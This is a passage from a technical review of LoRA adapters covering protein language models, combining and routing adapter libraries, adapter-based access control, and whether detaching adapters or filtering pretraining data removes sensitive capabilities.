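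*PROTLLM* (Zhuo, Chi and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by using an existing protein model. Zhuo and colleagues consider giving a language model protein sequences as text a poor solution, because its pretraining did not include large protein datasets. Instead, ProtST, an encoder built on ESM-2, turns each protein into a vector. A trained matrix converts the vector into a form that a 7-billion-weight LLaMA can use, and LoRA adapts LLaMA to this input. The encoder could not change during the main training stage because Zhuo and colleagues had computed its vectors in advance.

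Compared with ProtST alone, the combined system was slightly better at predicting interactions (89.9% against 88.2%) and slightly worse at predicting enzyme reactions. It improved most at naming the part of the cell where a protein works, raising a score that balances missed and wrong labels from 0.487 to 0.596. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger language model and the text they trained it on, which included about 165,000 passages from research papers and 90,000 database annotations. The encoder reads the sequences, so these scores are weak evidence about whether LoRA could have taught LLaMA to read them.

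Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025) directly compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in *ProtTeX*. They added 532 new tokens to Llama 3, 20 for amino acids and 512 for local shapes in the folded protein. They then trained the model on about 400,000 examples to answer questions about what proteins do. The score is the number of biological keywords that the model's answer shares with the correct one, divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two combined. If each answer has three keywords and they share two, the score is 2/4, or 50%.

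| Model | Weights trained | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, sequences as ordinary letters | All | 59.0 |
| 8B, new tokens | Rank-8 LoRA | 62.1 |
| 1B, new tokens | All | 65.0 |
| 8B, new tokens | All | 66.1 |
| 8B, new tokens, after training on sequences and structures | All | 70.6 |

LoRA scored 4 points below full fine-tuning on the 8-billion-weight model. It also scored below full fine-tuning of a model with an eighth as many weights, so being able to change many weights helped more here than any extra knowledge the larger text model had. One would expect this if the training had to store new information.

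But rank 8 may have been too small for this dataset. The adapter has about 21 million weights, which can store some 42 million bits, while the dataset contains 320 million tokens. A model does not have to memorise every token, but Thinking Machines found that low-rank adapters fall behind on large datasets even when the backbone is already competent. LoRA also learned more slowly in this experiment, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Ma and colleagues do not report whether the LoRA run trained the vectors for the new tokens. If it did not, the adapter had to work with untrained vectors.

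### How far the two kinds of backbone can be compared

The results fit the prediction, but the difference in tasks could also explain them. A rank-1 LoRA and a few thousand measurements were enough for ESM-2, whereas ProLLaMA used rank 128, new embeddings and tens of millions of sequences. However, ESM-2 only had to produce a number or a label, using a purpose-built head, while ProLLaMA had to generate whole proteins. Lv and colleagues also chose ProLLaMA's rank in advance, so the results don't show that it needed a rank that high.

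Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning does not distinguish the two kinds of backbone either. LoRA reached 94% of the fully fine-tuned score in *ProtTeX* and between 90% and 97% for many of the protein models that Zeisler and colleagues tested, even though those models were pretrained on huge numbers of proteins.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare even when the task has the same name. For example, in predicting which of ten locations a protein occupies, a frozen ESM-2 scored 80.6% in Zhang and Liu's experiments, while a frozen ProtT5 scored 61.3% on a different test set in Schmirler and colleagues' experiments. That difference is many times larger than the effect of LoRA in either study.

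The last two rows of the *ProtTeX* table give the cleanest comparison because they share a text backbone, an alphabet and a set of questions. The model in the last row was first pretrained for one epoch on about 2.8 million proteins with their structures, but without descriptions of their function. This raised its score on questions about function by 4.5 points, slightly more than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The text model evidently lacked some knowledge of proteins that pretraining could supply. Both runs trained every weight, so they do not show how much of that knowledge a larger LoRA could have held.

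## Combining adapters and building adapter libraries

Developers can train several adapters for the same backbone and combine them, instead of training one adapter on everything. A hospital might train one adapter on its drug list, another on its billing codes and another on writing discharge letters. How well a library of adapters works depends on what the adapters contain. If they hold different facts, the system has to choose the right adapter for each question, and merging them should damage the facts. If they mostly elicit abilities the backbone already has, the wrong adapter, or an average of all of them, should do nearly as well as the right one.

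### Stacking adapters and learning how to mix them

One way to combine adapters is to feed the output of one into the next. Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, did this to carry a task from one language to another. In each layer, a language adapter computes L, and a task adapter then uses L to compute T:

L = U_L ReLU(D_L h) + r

T = U_T ReLU(D_T L) + r

Here r is the layer's output and h is that output after normalisation. The matrix D compresses the numbers and the matrix U expands them, as in Houlsby and colleagues' adapters. Kunz and Holmström later tested this design by exchanging and removing language adapters, which often had little effect.

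Language adapters helped more in the original results. The task was to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and some of the 16 test languages, such as Quechua and Guarani, were missing from the backbone's pretraining. After training on English examples, a task adapter alone averaged 44.5 across the languages, on a score that balances missed and wrong names. Adding language adapters raised this to 52.3. The gain was probably larger here because the backbone had learned less about many of these languages.

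Another method runs several adapters side by side and learns how much of each to use. Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2020), in *AdapterFusion*, give adapter n a weight s_n that depends on the layer's output h and the adapter's own output z_n:

s_n = exp(Qh · Kz_n) / Σ_m exp(Qh · Kz_m)

The combined output is s₁Vz₁ + … + s_N Vz_N. Training on the target task sets the matrices Q, K and V, while the backbone and the adapters stay frozen.

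On 16 language-understanding tasks, BERT averaged 64.2% when only its output layer was trained, 76.1% with one adapter per task and 77.3% with fusion. Three tasks with small training sets account for more than four fifths of the gain from fusion. On the two largest datasets, fusion changed accuracy by about 0.1 points or less. This pattern would make sense if other tasks' adapters contain general language skills that a model cannot learn well from a few thousand examples. But the fusion layer could also have learned part of the task itself, because it is large and trains on the same examples. According to *I2I* (2023), one task's fusion layer adds 20–40% as many weights as the whole pretrained model. Training a fusion layer over random adapters would help separate these explanations.

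### Adding adapters together

LoRA adapters are easier to combine because each one is just a matrix, BA, that the model adds to W. The average of two adapters is

½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)

Many systems average the factors and then multiply them, which gives a different result:

(½B₁ + ½B₂)(½A₁ + ½A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two products are cross terms. They connect the inputs one adapter responds to with the outputs the other produces, and neither adapter learned those connections.

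Suppose one rank-1 adapter adds 4 units of "Alice's number" when the question is about Alice, and another adds 4 units of "Bob's number" when it is about Bob. If we multiply each adapter's two matrices and then average the products, a question about Alice adds 2 units of Alice's number. If we average the matrices first and then multiply, the same question adds 1 unit of Alice's number and 1 unit of Bob's, so the merged adapter no longer favors Alice's number over Bob's.

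The cross terms also depend on the signs of the factors, which are arbitrary. Reversing the signs of both B₂ and A₂ leaves the second adapter unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel, but it reverses the sign of both cross terms. Averaging the factors is harmless if the adapters share A, since the result is then ½(B₁ + B₂)A, the average of the two updates.

LoraHub, a system for reusing adapters on new tasks, multiplies weighted sums of the factors, so it includes cross terms. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, avoid them by adding the products:

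ΔW = α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

They call this concatenation because one can compute it by placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices, which makes a single adapter of twice the rank. A short extra training run sets α₁ and α₂ separately for each layer.

Concatenation can make the update too strong. Back and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they added several adapters at full strength. Multiplying every factor by 1/√N, where N is the number of adapters, turns the sum into an average. With this scaling, performance rose to roughly the level achieved by averaging the factors.

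TIES, first designed for merging fully fine-tuned models, resolves conflicts between adapters that change the same weight in opposite directions. It discards the smallest changes, chooses the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three adapters would change a weight by +5, −2 and −1, a plain average would change it by +0.67. TIES would change it by +5, because the positive total of 5 is larger than the negative total of 3. This keeps the strong change from being diluted but discards the other two adapters' changes to that weight.

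### Choosing adapters for each token

Routing avoids some of this interference by using only the adapters that seem relevant. Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*, introduced a method called Arrow, which needs no further training and no access to the adapters' training data. For each adapter, it finds the input direction v that BA amplifies most, using the singular value decomposition. At each token and layer, it scores the adapter by

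|v · h|

where h is the model's internal state. The absolute value is necessary because v and −v describe the same direction. Arrow keeps the adapters with the highest scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the factors using those weights. Cross terms therefore remain whenever it selects more than one adapter.

Ostapenko and colleagues trained 256 adapters on separate tasks and tested the library on ten other tests of common sense, question answering, reasoning and programming. The table gives average accuracy.

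| Method | Phi-2 (2.8B weights) | Mistral (7B weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 63.8 | 59.5 |
| Average of all 256 adapters | 64.8 | 61.9 |
| Arrow | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| One adapter trained on all the tasks | 65.5 | 63.1 |
| Average of ten adapters, each trained on similar tasks | 67.1 | 64.6 |

Averaging 256 adapters removes almost everything specific to any one of them, yet the average still produced 36% of Arrow's gain on Phi-2 and 49% on Mistral. The average must mostly preserve what the adapters have in common, such as following instructions or answering in the expected form. This is close to what we would expect if the adapters elicit shared abilities. But choosing among the adapters still helped, so they were not interchangeable.

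Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs*, ran a similar comparison using invented people, marriages and cities, so that no backbone could already know the facts. They trained an adapter to answer questions such as where Narik's spouse was born, and on its own it answered every test question correctly. They then put it in a library with two adapters trained on related facts, one on who married whom and one on who came from where. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

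| Backbone | Average of three adapters | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41 | 97 |

Averaging just three adapters lost nearly all the answers in the three smaller models, and even Arrow lost many. The two studies used different models and placed their adapters in different layers, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable. Still, the distinction between holding and eliciting knowledge predicts this contrast. Invented facts depend on selecting the right adapter, while part of a general improvement survives when hundreds of adapters are averaged.

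### Many small adapters or one large one

A system that always chose the right adapter could divide a large body of facts among many small ones. Back and colleagues tested this with a 64,000-token phone book of invented names and numbers. They trained one rank-32 adapter on the whole book and eight rank-4 adapters on one-eighth each, so both systems had the same number of trained weights. With perfect routing, the small adapters kept high accuracy, while the large one did poorly.

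Back and colleagues attribute this to the large adapter running out of capacity, but the phone numbers would take up only a tiny part of that capacity, as in their single-adapter experiments. Short training is again a likelier cause. Each small adapter had to learn only an eighth of the entries, so with the same number of training steps it would have practised each entry eight times as often. Perfect routing also helps the small adapters somewhat, because it narrows the possible answers to an eighth of the phone book before the model begins.

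In practice, a system has to predict which adapter to use. Back and colleagues trained one adapter on each of the 15 papers in PaperQA, then used a standard text-search model to select the adapter whose paper best matched each question. This did worse than always using the right paper's adapter, and worse than using a single adapter trained on all the papers. The wrong paper's adapter was evidently a poor substitute for the right one, which suggests that the adapters held information specific to their papers.

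Merging the three best matches with TIES recovered most of the loss, bringing performance close to the single adapter's. DARE, which randomly discards some of each adapter's weights and enlarges the rest, did worse. To isolate the effect of merging from routing errors, Back and colleagues merged only the adapters for the papers that the questions came from. Performance fell steadily as the number of adapters rose from one to five, even though every necessary adapter was present. Some of this drop may come from weakening each update rather than from conflicts between them, since averaging five adapters reduces each to a fifth of its strength.

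Long stories are harder to divide, because an answer may depend on events far apart. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about such stories, Back and colleagues trained a rank-16 adapter on each whole story and a rank-4 adapter on each section of about 2,000 tokens. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
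|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 13.1 | 16.4 |
| One adapter for the story | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| The best-matching section's adapter | 20.0 | 19.1 |
| Three best-matching adapters, merged | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Story in the prompt | 33.8 | 35.2 |
| Story in the prompt, plus three merged adapters | 38.8 | 37.2 |

For Llama, choosing one section's adapter gave about half the gain of the whole-story adapter. This fits with the adapters holding parts of the story, but the last row suggests that they also did something else. There, the whole story is in the prompt, so an adapter has no facts to add, yet three merged adapters still raised Llama's score by 5 points. They may have taught the model to answer in the short style of the reference answers, or made it better at finding details in the text. Either effect could also explain some of the gain when the story is not in the prompt. Testing an adapter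 trained on a different story would show how much.

On QuALITY, the multiple-choice test about long articles, style matters less. Llama scored 37.8% when text search chose one section's adapter and 42.4% when three were merged, matching its score with one adapter for the whole article. When Arrow chose the single adapter, Llama scored 33.7%, barely above the bare backbone's 32.0%. But Arrow did better than text search on NarrativeQA with Qwen, so neither method was consistently better.

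### Whether a model can combine facts from two adapters

An adapter library would be more useful if a model could draw a conclusion from facts in two different adapters. For example, if one adapter has learned that Narik's spouse is Frosk and another that Frosk was born in Zint, a model with both should be able to infer that Narik's spouse was born in Zint. Chen and colleagues tested this with a library that included both adapters but left out the adapter trained on the combined answers. Accuracy stayed below 10%, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step.

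They also give a theoretical reason for the failure. In a simplified network with one layer, each adapter learns to recognise a particular question and change the answer. The question about Narik's spouse's birthplace partly resembles both of the questions the adapters learned, so both respond at once. Leaving out the old answers that they suppress, their combined effect is

c₁ · Frosk + c₂ · Zint

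where c₁ and c₂ depend on how closely the question resembles each adapter's training question. The network mixes the two answers, because a single layer has no opportunity to find Frosk first and then look up Frosk's birthplace. Changing the weights of the adapters only changes the proportions of the mixture. Real language models have many layers and can write down intermediate steps, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

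Merging does not seem to be the main problem. Chen and colleagues also trained a single adapter on both sets of facts, and it did just as badly, scoring 0% on invented names and cities for most models. The backbone combined separately learned facts poorly even when they were in the same adapter.

Training the adapters to write out the steps largely solved the problem. The facts to be combined were false spouses and birthplaces for real people. Each adapter learned only one of the two sets, but its training data also included worked two-step examples about invented people. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy with Arrow rose from 7.8% to 94.1%, and was still 92.2% when the worked examples used different pairs of relations, such as where someone's spouse studied. The additional examples did not help without the written steps, and accuracy was 3.9%.

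Chen and colleagues conclude that combining LoRAs works for new tasks only if the adapters' training data already represent those tasks. But the worked examples contained none of the facts needed for the test, so each adapter must have held its own facts in a form the combined system could use. The system had failed earlier because it did not routinely state the intermediate answer. Once the model has written "Frosk", the next step is an ordinary question that the other adapter has learned to answer, and Arrow can switch adapters between tokens.

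### Combining skills

Skills should be easier to combine than facts if the backbone already has most of what the skills require. Prabhakar and colleagues trained two LoRAs for the original 7-billion-weight Llama, one on mathematics and one on programming. They tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school word problems rewritten with much larger numbers. The model could write a short program and let Python do the arithmetic. The backbone solved 5.9% of the problems, the programming adapter 8.0%, the mathematics adapter 14.2% and the two adapters concatenated 21.1%. A single adapter trained on both datasets solved 18.8%.

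Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the combined adapters must have solved some problems that neither could solve alone. The mathematics adapter added about 8 points to the backbone's score and the programming adapter about 2, so separately they should have solved at most about 16% of the problems between them. This assumes that each adapter still solved every problem the backbone did. Without that assumption, they could have solved up to 22.2% between them, more than the combined adapters did. The result therefore suggests that the skills combined, but does not prove it.

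The programming adapter may have contributed a habit of writing programs more than knowledge. The merged models wrote a program in over 99% of their answers, while the adapter trained on both datasets sometimes failed to write one, even with eight examples in the prompt. The weights α₁ and α₂ came from further training on a sample of both datasets, and setting them both to ½ gave worse results. Merging lost its advantage over mixing the data in a test with three adapters, each trained on a different way of formatting the same prompts.

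Prabhakar and colleagues also tested a task that needed both specialised facts and a general skill, answering questions about *Dungeons & Dragons*. They trained one adapter on a manual for the game and another on general instructions. The instruction adapter did better than the manual adapter, although it had not seen the manual. Teaching the model how to answer evidently helped more than any accessible knowledge the manual adapter had stored. The merged pair did better than pairs merged by most of the other methods, but worse than systems that looked up passages in the manual.

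The gains in *LoraHub* look even more like elicitation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained adapters for FLAN-T5 on nearly 200 tasks that the backbone had already been fine-tuned on. For each of 27 new tasks, they picked 20 adapters at random and used five examples to search for the best weights for combining them. Average accuracy rose from 27.0% for the bare backbone to 34.7%, compared with 31.7% for the best single adapter and 37.7% for a new LoRA trained on the five examples.

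About 70% of LoraHub's total gain over the backbone came from three multiple-choice tasks, where it raised scores of 0%, 0% and 6.7% to between 45% and 63%. Guessing would score much higher than the backbone did, so the backbone must have been giving answers in a form that the test did not accept. LoraHub scored 1.0% on completing sequences of brackets and the backbone scored 1.3%, while the LoRA trained on five examples reached 22.2%. Reweighting the old adapters could correct the form of an answer but not supply the skill of completing brackets.

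Combining adapters can also suppress skills the backbone already has. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on ordinary word problems and another on versions with one extra clause. They then combined the two and tested the combination on versions with two extra clauses. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
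| Backbone alone | 5 | 47 | 68 |
| Average of two adapters | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Arrow | 9 | 19 | 27 |

Chen and colleagues found that adapters halved the specialised backbones' score, to 34%, on harder problems than either adapter had seen. That score would have looked like a success if they had not also tested the bare backbones. The backbones had learned to solve problems partly by writing Python, and they suggest that training the adapters on solutions in ordinary prose made the models abandon this method.

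### Public adapters and random ones

Researchers usually train their own adapters for these experiments, on carefully chosen tasks. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) instead collected 958 adapters that users had published for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples available for each task. The table gives average accuracy. The methods in the last three rows used the labelled examples to tune how much each adapter contributed to each matrix.

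| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 46.7 |
| Average of 30 random public adapters | 49.6 |
| Arrow, with 30 public adapters | 47.1 |
| New LoRA trained on the 100 examples | 65.7 |
| 30 public adapters, tuned mixture | 65.2 |
| New LoRA plus 30 public adapters, tuned mixture | 67.5 |
| New LoRA plus 30 adapters of random numbers, tuned mixture | 67.2 |

The public adapters helped very little until they were tuned. They then nearly matched a new LoRA, but much of that improvement may have come from the tuning itself. Mixing 30 adapters separately in each of Llama's 224 adapted matrices can mean fitting up to 6,720 numbers to the 100 examples, and TinyLoRA raised scores by training far fewer.

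The row with random numbers is the most useful control. Once the mixture included a LoRA trained on the target task, replacing the public adapters with random ones lowered the score by only 0.3 points, so there is little reason to think that knowledge in the public adapters produced the gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra adapters act as regularisation, preventing the model from fitting its few examples too closely. However, standard regularisation methods gave at most 65.9%, so this explanation may be incomplete.

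Some of the public adapters were useful. When no LoRA for the target task was available, choosing adapters by their scores on the labelled examples worked better than choosing them at random. Liu and colleagues also built a library from their own 62 adapters, many of them from closely related tasks. Mixing in these adapters consistently helped more than mixing in public ones. As they excluded the most relevant adapters, the benefit shrank until it was about the same as with random numbers. Adapters can therefore pass on something specific to a task, but only to tasks that closely resemble it.

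These results complicate the prediction about elicitation. If the wrong adapter works as well as the right one, the adapters may be eliciting a shared ability, or they may be contributing nothing while a few tuned coefficients account for the performance. An experiment needs to test both the backbone alone and random adapters to distinguish these cases.

### Libraries made from documents

Some libraries contain one adapter for each document, so that a model can use the document without having it in the prompt. Back and colleagues describe one such system, Parametric RAG, which retrieves the adapters for the documents that match a question and merges them by concatenation. In their own tests, merging by concatenation collapsed until they rescaled it.

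Caccia and colleagues use a different training method to build what they call knowledge modules, in which the adapter learns to make the backbone respond without a document as it would with the document in the prompt. In tests by Back and colleagues, this method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on NarrativeQA from 13.1 for the bare backbone to 29.1, slightly above the 27.1 from an ordinary adapter. On QuALITY, it scored 30.2%, slightly below the bare backbone and far below an ordinary adapter. The same training method can therefore appear to store knowledge successfully on one test and give no improvement on another.

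Training an adapter for every document takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The hypernetwork reads the backbone's internal representation of a document, compresses it, and produces a LoRA in one step. The system then attaches this LoRA to the backbone.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a much larger backbone, the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash. The hypernetwork learned to produce adapters that let the backbone reproduce a document of up to 4,096 tokens. On documents not seen in training, the adapted model's most probable next token was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with about 63% for the bare backbone. A good language model can guess most words of an ordinary text from the words before them, so without the bare backbone's score, a reader might credit the adapter with storing far more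 than it did.

The adapter still corrected about three fifths of the backbone's errors. Apart from the preceding words, the adapter was the model's only source of information about the document, so it probably held many of the details. But the hypernetwork might also produce adapters that improve predictions for any similar document. Testing one document's adapter on another document would show how much of the gain is specific to the original. The test also gave the model the correct preceding text at every step, which made the task easier than answering a question about the document from memory.

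Biologists have started to share adapters too. SaprotHub is an online collection of adapters for Saprot, a protein language model that reads both the amino acids and the local shape of a protein. A laboratory can reuse another's adapter for a property such as heat stability without needing the original measurements. To test the backbone without the adapter, the laboratory can train a new prediction head on the backbone's frozen embeddings, as Schmirler and colleagues did with other protein models. Liu and colleagues' results suggest also comparing the shared adapter with a new one trained on whatever measurements the second laboratory already has. If the shared adapter does no better than the new one, the second laboratory has gained little from the first laboratory's data.

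## What detaching an adapter removes and what it leaves

Some developers would like to keep knowledge of a sensitive domain, such as patient records or ways of attacking computers, in a module they can remove for most users. LoRA adapters seem well suited to this because detaching one restores the original backbone exactly. The protection this gives depends on how much of that knowledge the backbone already contained.

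### Removing data, behaviour and capability

A bank that trains an adapter on confidential fraud reports and later detaches it might want any of three guarantees. Data removal means the reports no longer influence the model. Behaviour removal means the model no longer explains these frauds when asked. Capability removal means nobody can get the model to explain them again with a little prompting or training.

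Detaching the adapter always removes the data it learned from the reports, but if one of them was also in the pretraining data, the backbone keeps whatever it learned from it. Detaching often removes the behaviour too, but not if the backbone could already explain the frauds without the adapter. It removes the capability only if the backbone never learned the domain, since training as few as 13 parameters may bring out a latent skill. Donoway and colleagues point out that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while having to teach a missing one is a higher and more predictable barrier.

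The guarantee a developer needs depends on who can access the weights. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, outsiders can try prompts but can't retrain it unless the developer sells fine-tuning. Once the weights are public or stolen, anyone can retrain them, and removing a behaviour offers little protection.

If an adapter stores the bank's reports, its file is confidential and needs protecting too. There is little reason to steal an adapter that only elicits a general understanding of fraud, since a thief could train a similar one on public examples.

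### Adapters as access controls

In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) imagine a hospital where a cardiologist and a finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The system looks for relevant adapters only among those each person may use. The cardiologist's answer can draw on patient records, while the finance employee's draws on payroll and supply costs.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on about a million web pages from 21 websites, with one rank-64 adapter for each website. The model read the first half of a page and had to predict the second half. The table gives perplexity, so lower is better. In the third column, the system had to pick an adapter from a different website. In the last column, they had deleted the tested pages and retrained the website's adapter on the rest.

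| Backbone | Adapter trained on the page | Another website's adapter | Same website's adapter, retrained without the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

For Falcon, these figures correspond to 1.5 bits per token with the page's own adapter, 4.0 with another website's and 3.7 after deletion. Most of the adapter's benefit therefore came from memorising particular pages, and only a little from general knowledge of the website. This is good evidence that the adapters held the pages and that deletion removed them. Deletion required retraining only one adapter, which took as little as an eightieth of the work of fine-tuning on the whole collection.

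The table has no column for the bare backbone, so it doesn't show what a user without any adapter could still get. The wrong adapter may well be worse than none, because a perplexity of 68 is surprisingly bad for a 7-billion-parameter model reading ordinary web pages, and Gemma's other adapters probably made it worse. Falcon's pretraining data also came mainly from the web and may have included some of the same pages, in which case deleting them from an adapter would not remove them from Falcon.

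Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, tried to prove that three designs for such systems enforce their permissions. The first activates a separate adapter for each domain a user may see, the second merges those adapters in advance, and the third trains a new adapter on each permitted combination of data. For all three, they proved that a user's answers come only from the pretrained weights and adapters trained on permitted data, assuming that nobody tampers with the credentials. The proof can't limit what the backbone contributes, because the backbone takes part in every answer.

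Their main measurement, access advantage, has the same gap. It compares a model's responses with the right adapter to its responses with another domain's adapter. One version compares the quality of the answers. The other uses membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular example. If the right adapter scores 80%, the wrong one 50% and the bare backbone 70%, most of the competence is available to everyone, even though the 30-point difference between adapters suggests effective control.

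One of the datasets, WMDP, makes this a practical concern because its multiple-choice questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Llama-3.1-8B with separate adapters answered 84% of the training questions and 49% of the test questions correctly. *Permissioned LLMs* compares these scores with other kinds of fine-tuning, but not with the backbone alone, which might have answered many of the test questions correctly. Jayaraman and colleagues chose WMDP partly because it appeared after the backbone's training data ended, but new questions can ask about facts that have been in textbooks for decades.

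Later systems mostly refine how permissions work. *AC-LoRA* keeps an adapter for each restricted dataset and selects among them by the user's permissions and how closely the question matches each dataset. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), adapters represent different policies, such as revealing or masking personal details, and an authorised request carries a token that unlocks fuller answers. If an adapter only masks details stored elsewhere in the model, detaching it would remove the masking but not the details.

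*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities without damaging the model. Instead of dividing knowledge among parameters, it steers the model's activations according to the user's permissions. This can change the model's behaviour, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the steering.

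### Measuring the cost of regaining a capability

A tester can find out whether detaching an adapter has removed a capability by trying to restore it. The tester would fine-tune the bare backbone on increasing amounts of domain data, recording its score each time, and then vary the number of trained weights and the amount of computation. A control backbone, pretrained in the same way but without the domain, would receive the same training. Excess description length could also measure how many bits each backbone absorbed.

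Here are two invented curves for an adapter trained on tax law. The scores are percentages of correct answers after the adapter's removal.

| Tokens of tax law used for retraining | Detached backbone | Control backbone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 72 | 35 |
| 1 million | 77 | 46 |
| 10 million | 80 | 62 |
| 100 million | 82 | 79 |

The two backbones look almost the same before retraining, but the detached backbone passes 60% with 10,000 tokens of retraining (about 20 pages), while the control needs nearly 10 million. The backbone evidently held a lot of knowledge of tax law, and the adapter had mostly elicited it. If the detached backbone's scores had followed the control's, the adapter would have held the domain knowledge, and detaching it would have worked as well as never training on tax law. A test using only 100 million tokens would have missed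 most of the difference.

The tester has to try hard to recover the skill, by retraining at several learning rates and by using prompts and repeated sampling. The test questions should differ from those used in retraining, so that memorised answers don't count. The retraining data should also be something an outsider could obtain, because a thief who needs the bank's own reports to restore the skill is not much of a threat to the bank.

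The control is the expensive part because it requires pretraining a second backbone. Outsiders can't do this for models such as Llama, whose full pretraining data are not public. Researchers who pretrain their own models can, at least on a smaller scale.

### Adapters on backbones that never saw the domain

The most direct way to keep a domain out of a backbone is to filter it out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text over 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering did no noticeable harm to unrelated abilities.

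In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) pretrained a backbone with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code, leaving out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then froze the backbone and trained a separate LoRA on about 40 million tokens from each missing domain. For comparison, they pretrained models on data that included at most one of the four domains.

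The model with its adapter attached did about as well on a domain as a model that had seen the domain in pretraining. This result was less certain in advance than the other, that the model was about as hard to retrain as a filtered model once the adapter was detached. That almost follows from the design, because detaching the adapter leaves a filtered model. To match pretraining, however, the adapter had to hold material the backbone had never seen. Each adapter had ample capacity for this, since its roughly 49 million weights could store about 98 million bits at 2 bits per weight, or more than 2 bits for every token in its domain. Roland and colleagues warn that LoRA might do worse with larger domains or longer training.

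Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. The table comes from a smaller version of the experiment, with 26-million-weight models trained on children's stories. Four topics, such as alien encounters, replaced the sensitive domains. For the last column, they retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

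| Method | Topic available | Topic removed | Removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered backbone | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Removable modules trained from the start (GRAM) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary pretraining, then unlearning | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even a model that had never seen a story about aliens reached 0.78, because such stories use mostly the same language as other stories. Showing that a domain was removed therefore requires a comparison with a control model trained on data filtered to exclude it, not just a low score. After unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget, the model recovered almost completely. It had learned the topics in pretraining, like a backbone that already knows the domain when someone attaches an adapter.

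LoRA's low figures don't mean it removed topics better than filtering did. All the methods except filtering had the same total amount of training, and LoRA used some of it on the adapters. Its backbone was therefore weaker on ordinary stories too, with a ratio of 0.84 against 0.96 for filtering. Retraining raised both by about the same amount.

Roland and colleagues also compared models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind on the missing domains and recovered less after retraining. The team suggests that small models mostly learn general language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a domain. But part of the trend in recovery comes from the test itself, because every model got the same half a million tokens per domain for retraining. This was about a fifth of the domain's original training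 data for the smallest model, but only 0.2% for the largest. A determined attacker would probably use more data on a larger model.

### Steering a domain into removable weights

Filtering works only if developers can find the text they want to leave out. It also requires a separate pretraining run for each combination of domains, unless they add adapters afterwards. Developers can instead include the sensitive text in pretraining but restrict which weights it updates.

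Training normally sends error signals, called gradients, back through the whole network to adjust its weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. The mask usually consists of ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which block it. Text about viruses could then change only a chosen part of the network, and removing that part should remove what the text taught.

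*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) develops a variant of gradient routing called selective gradient masking and tests it on an artificial bilingual dataset and on removing biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The method balanced removing the target knowledge and keeping the rest better than filtering or earlier forms of gradient routing did. Regaining the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as after a standard unlearning method. However, selective gradient masking makes training less efficient.

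GRAM, or gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is Roland and colleagues' version. Each layer has a large core and a small extra module for each domain:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module are both on. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only some of the time.

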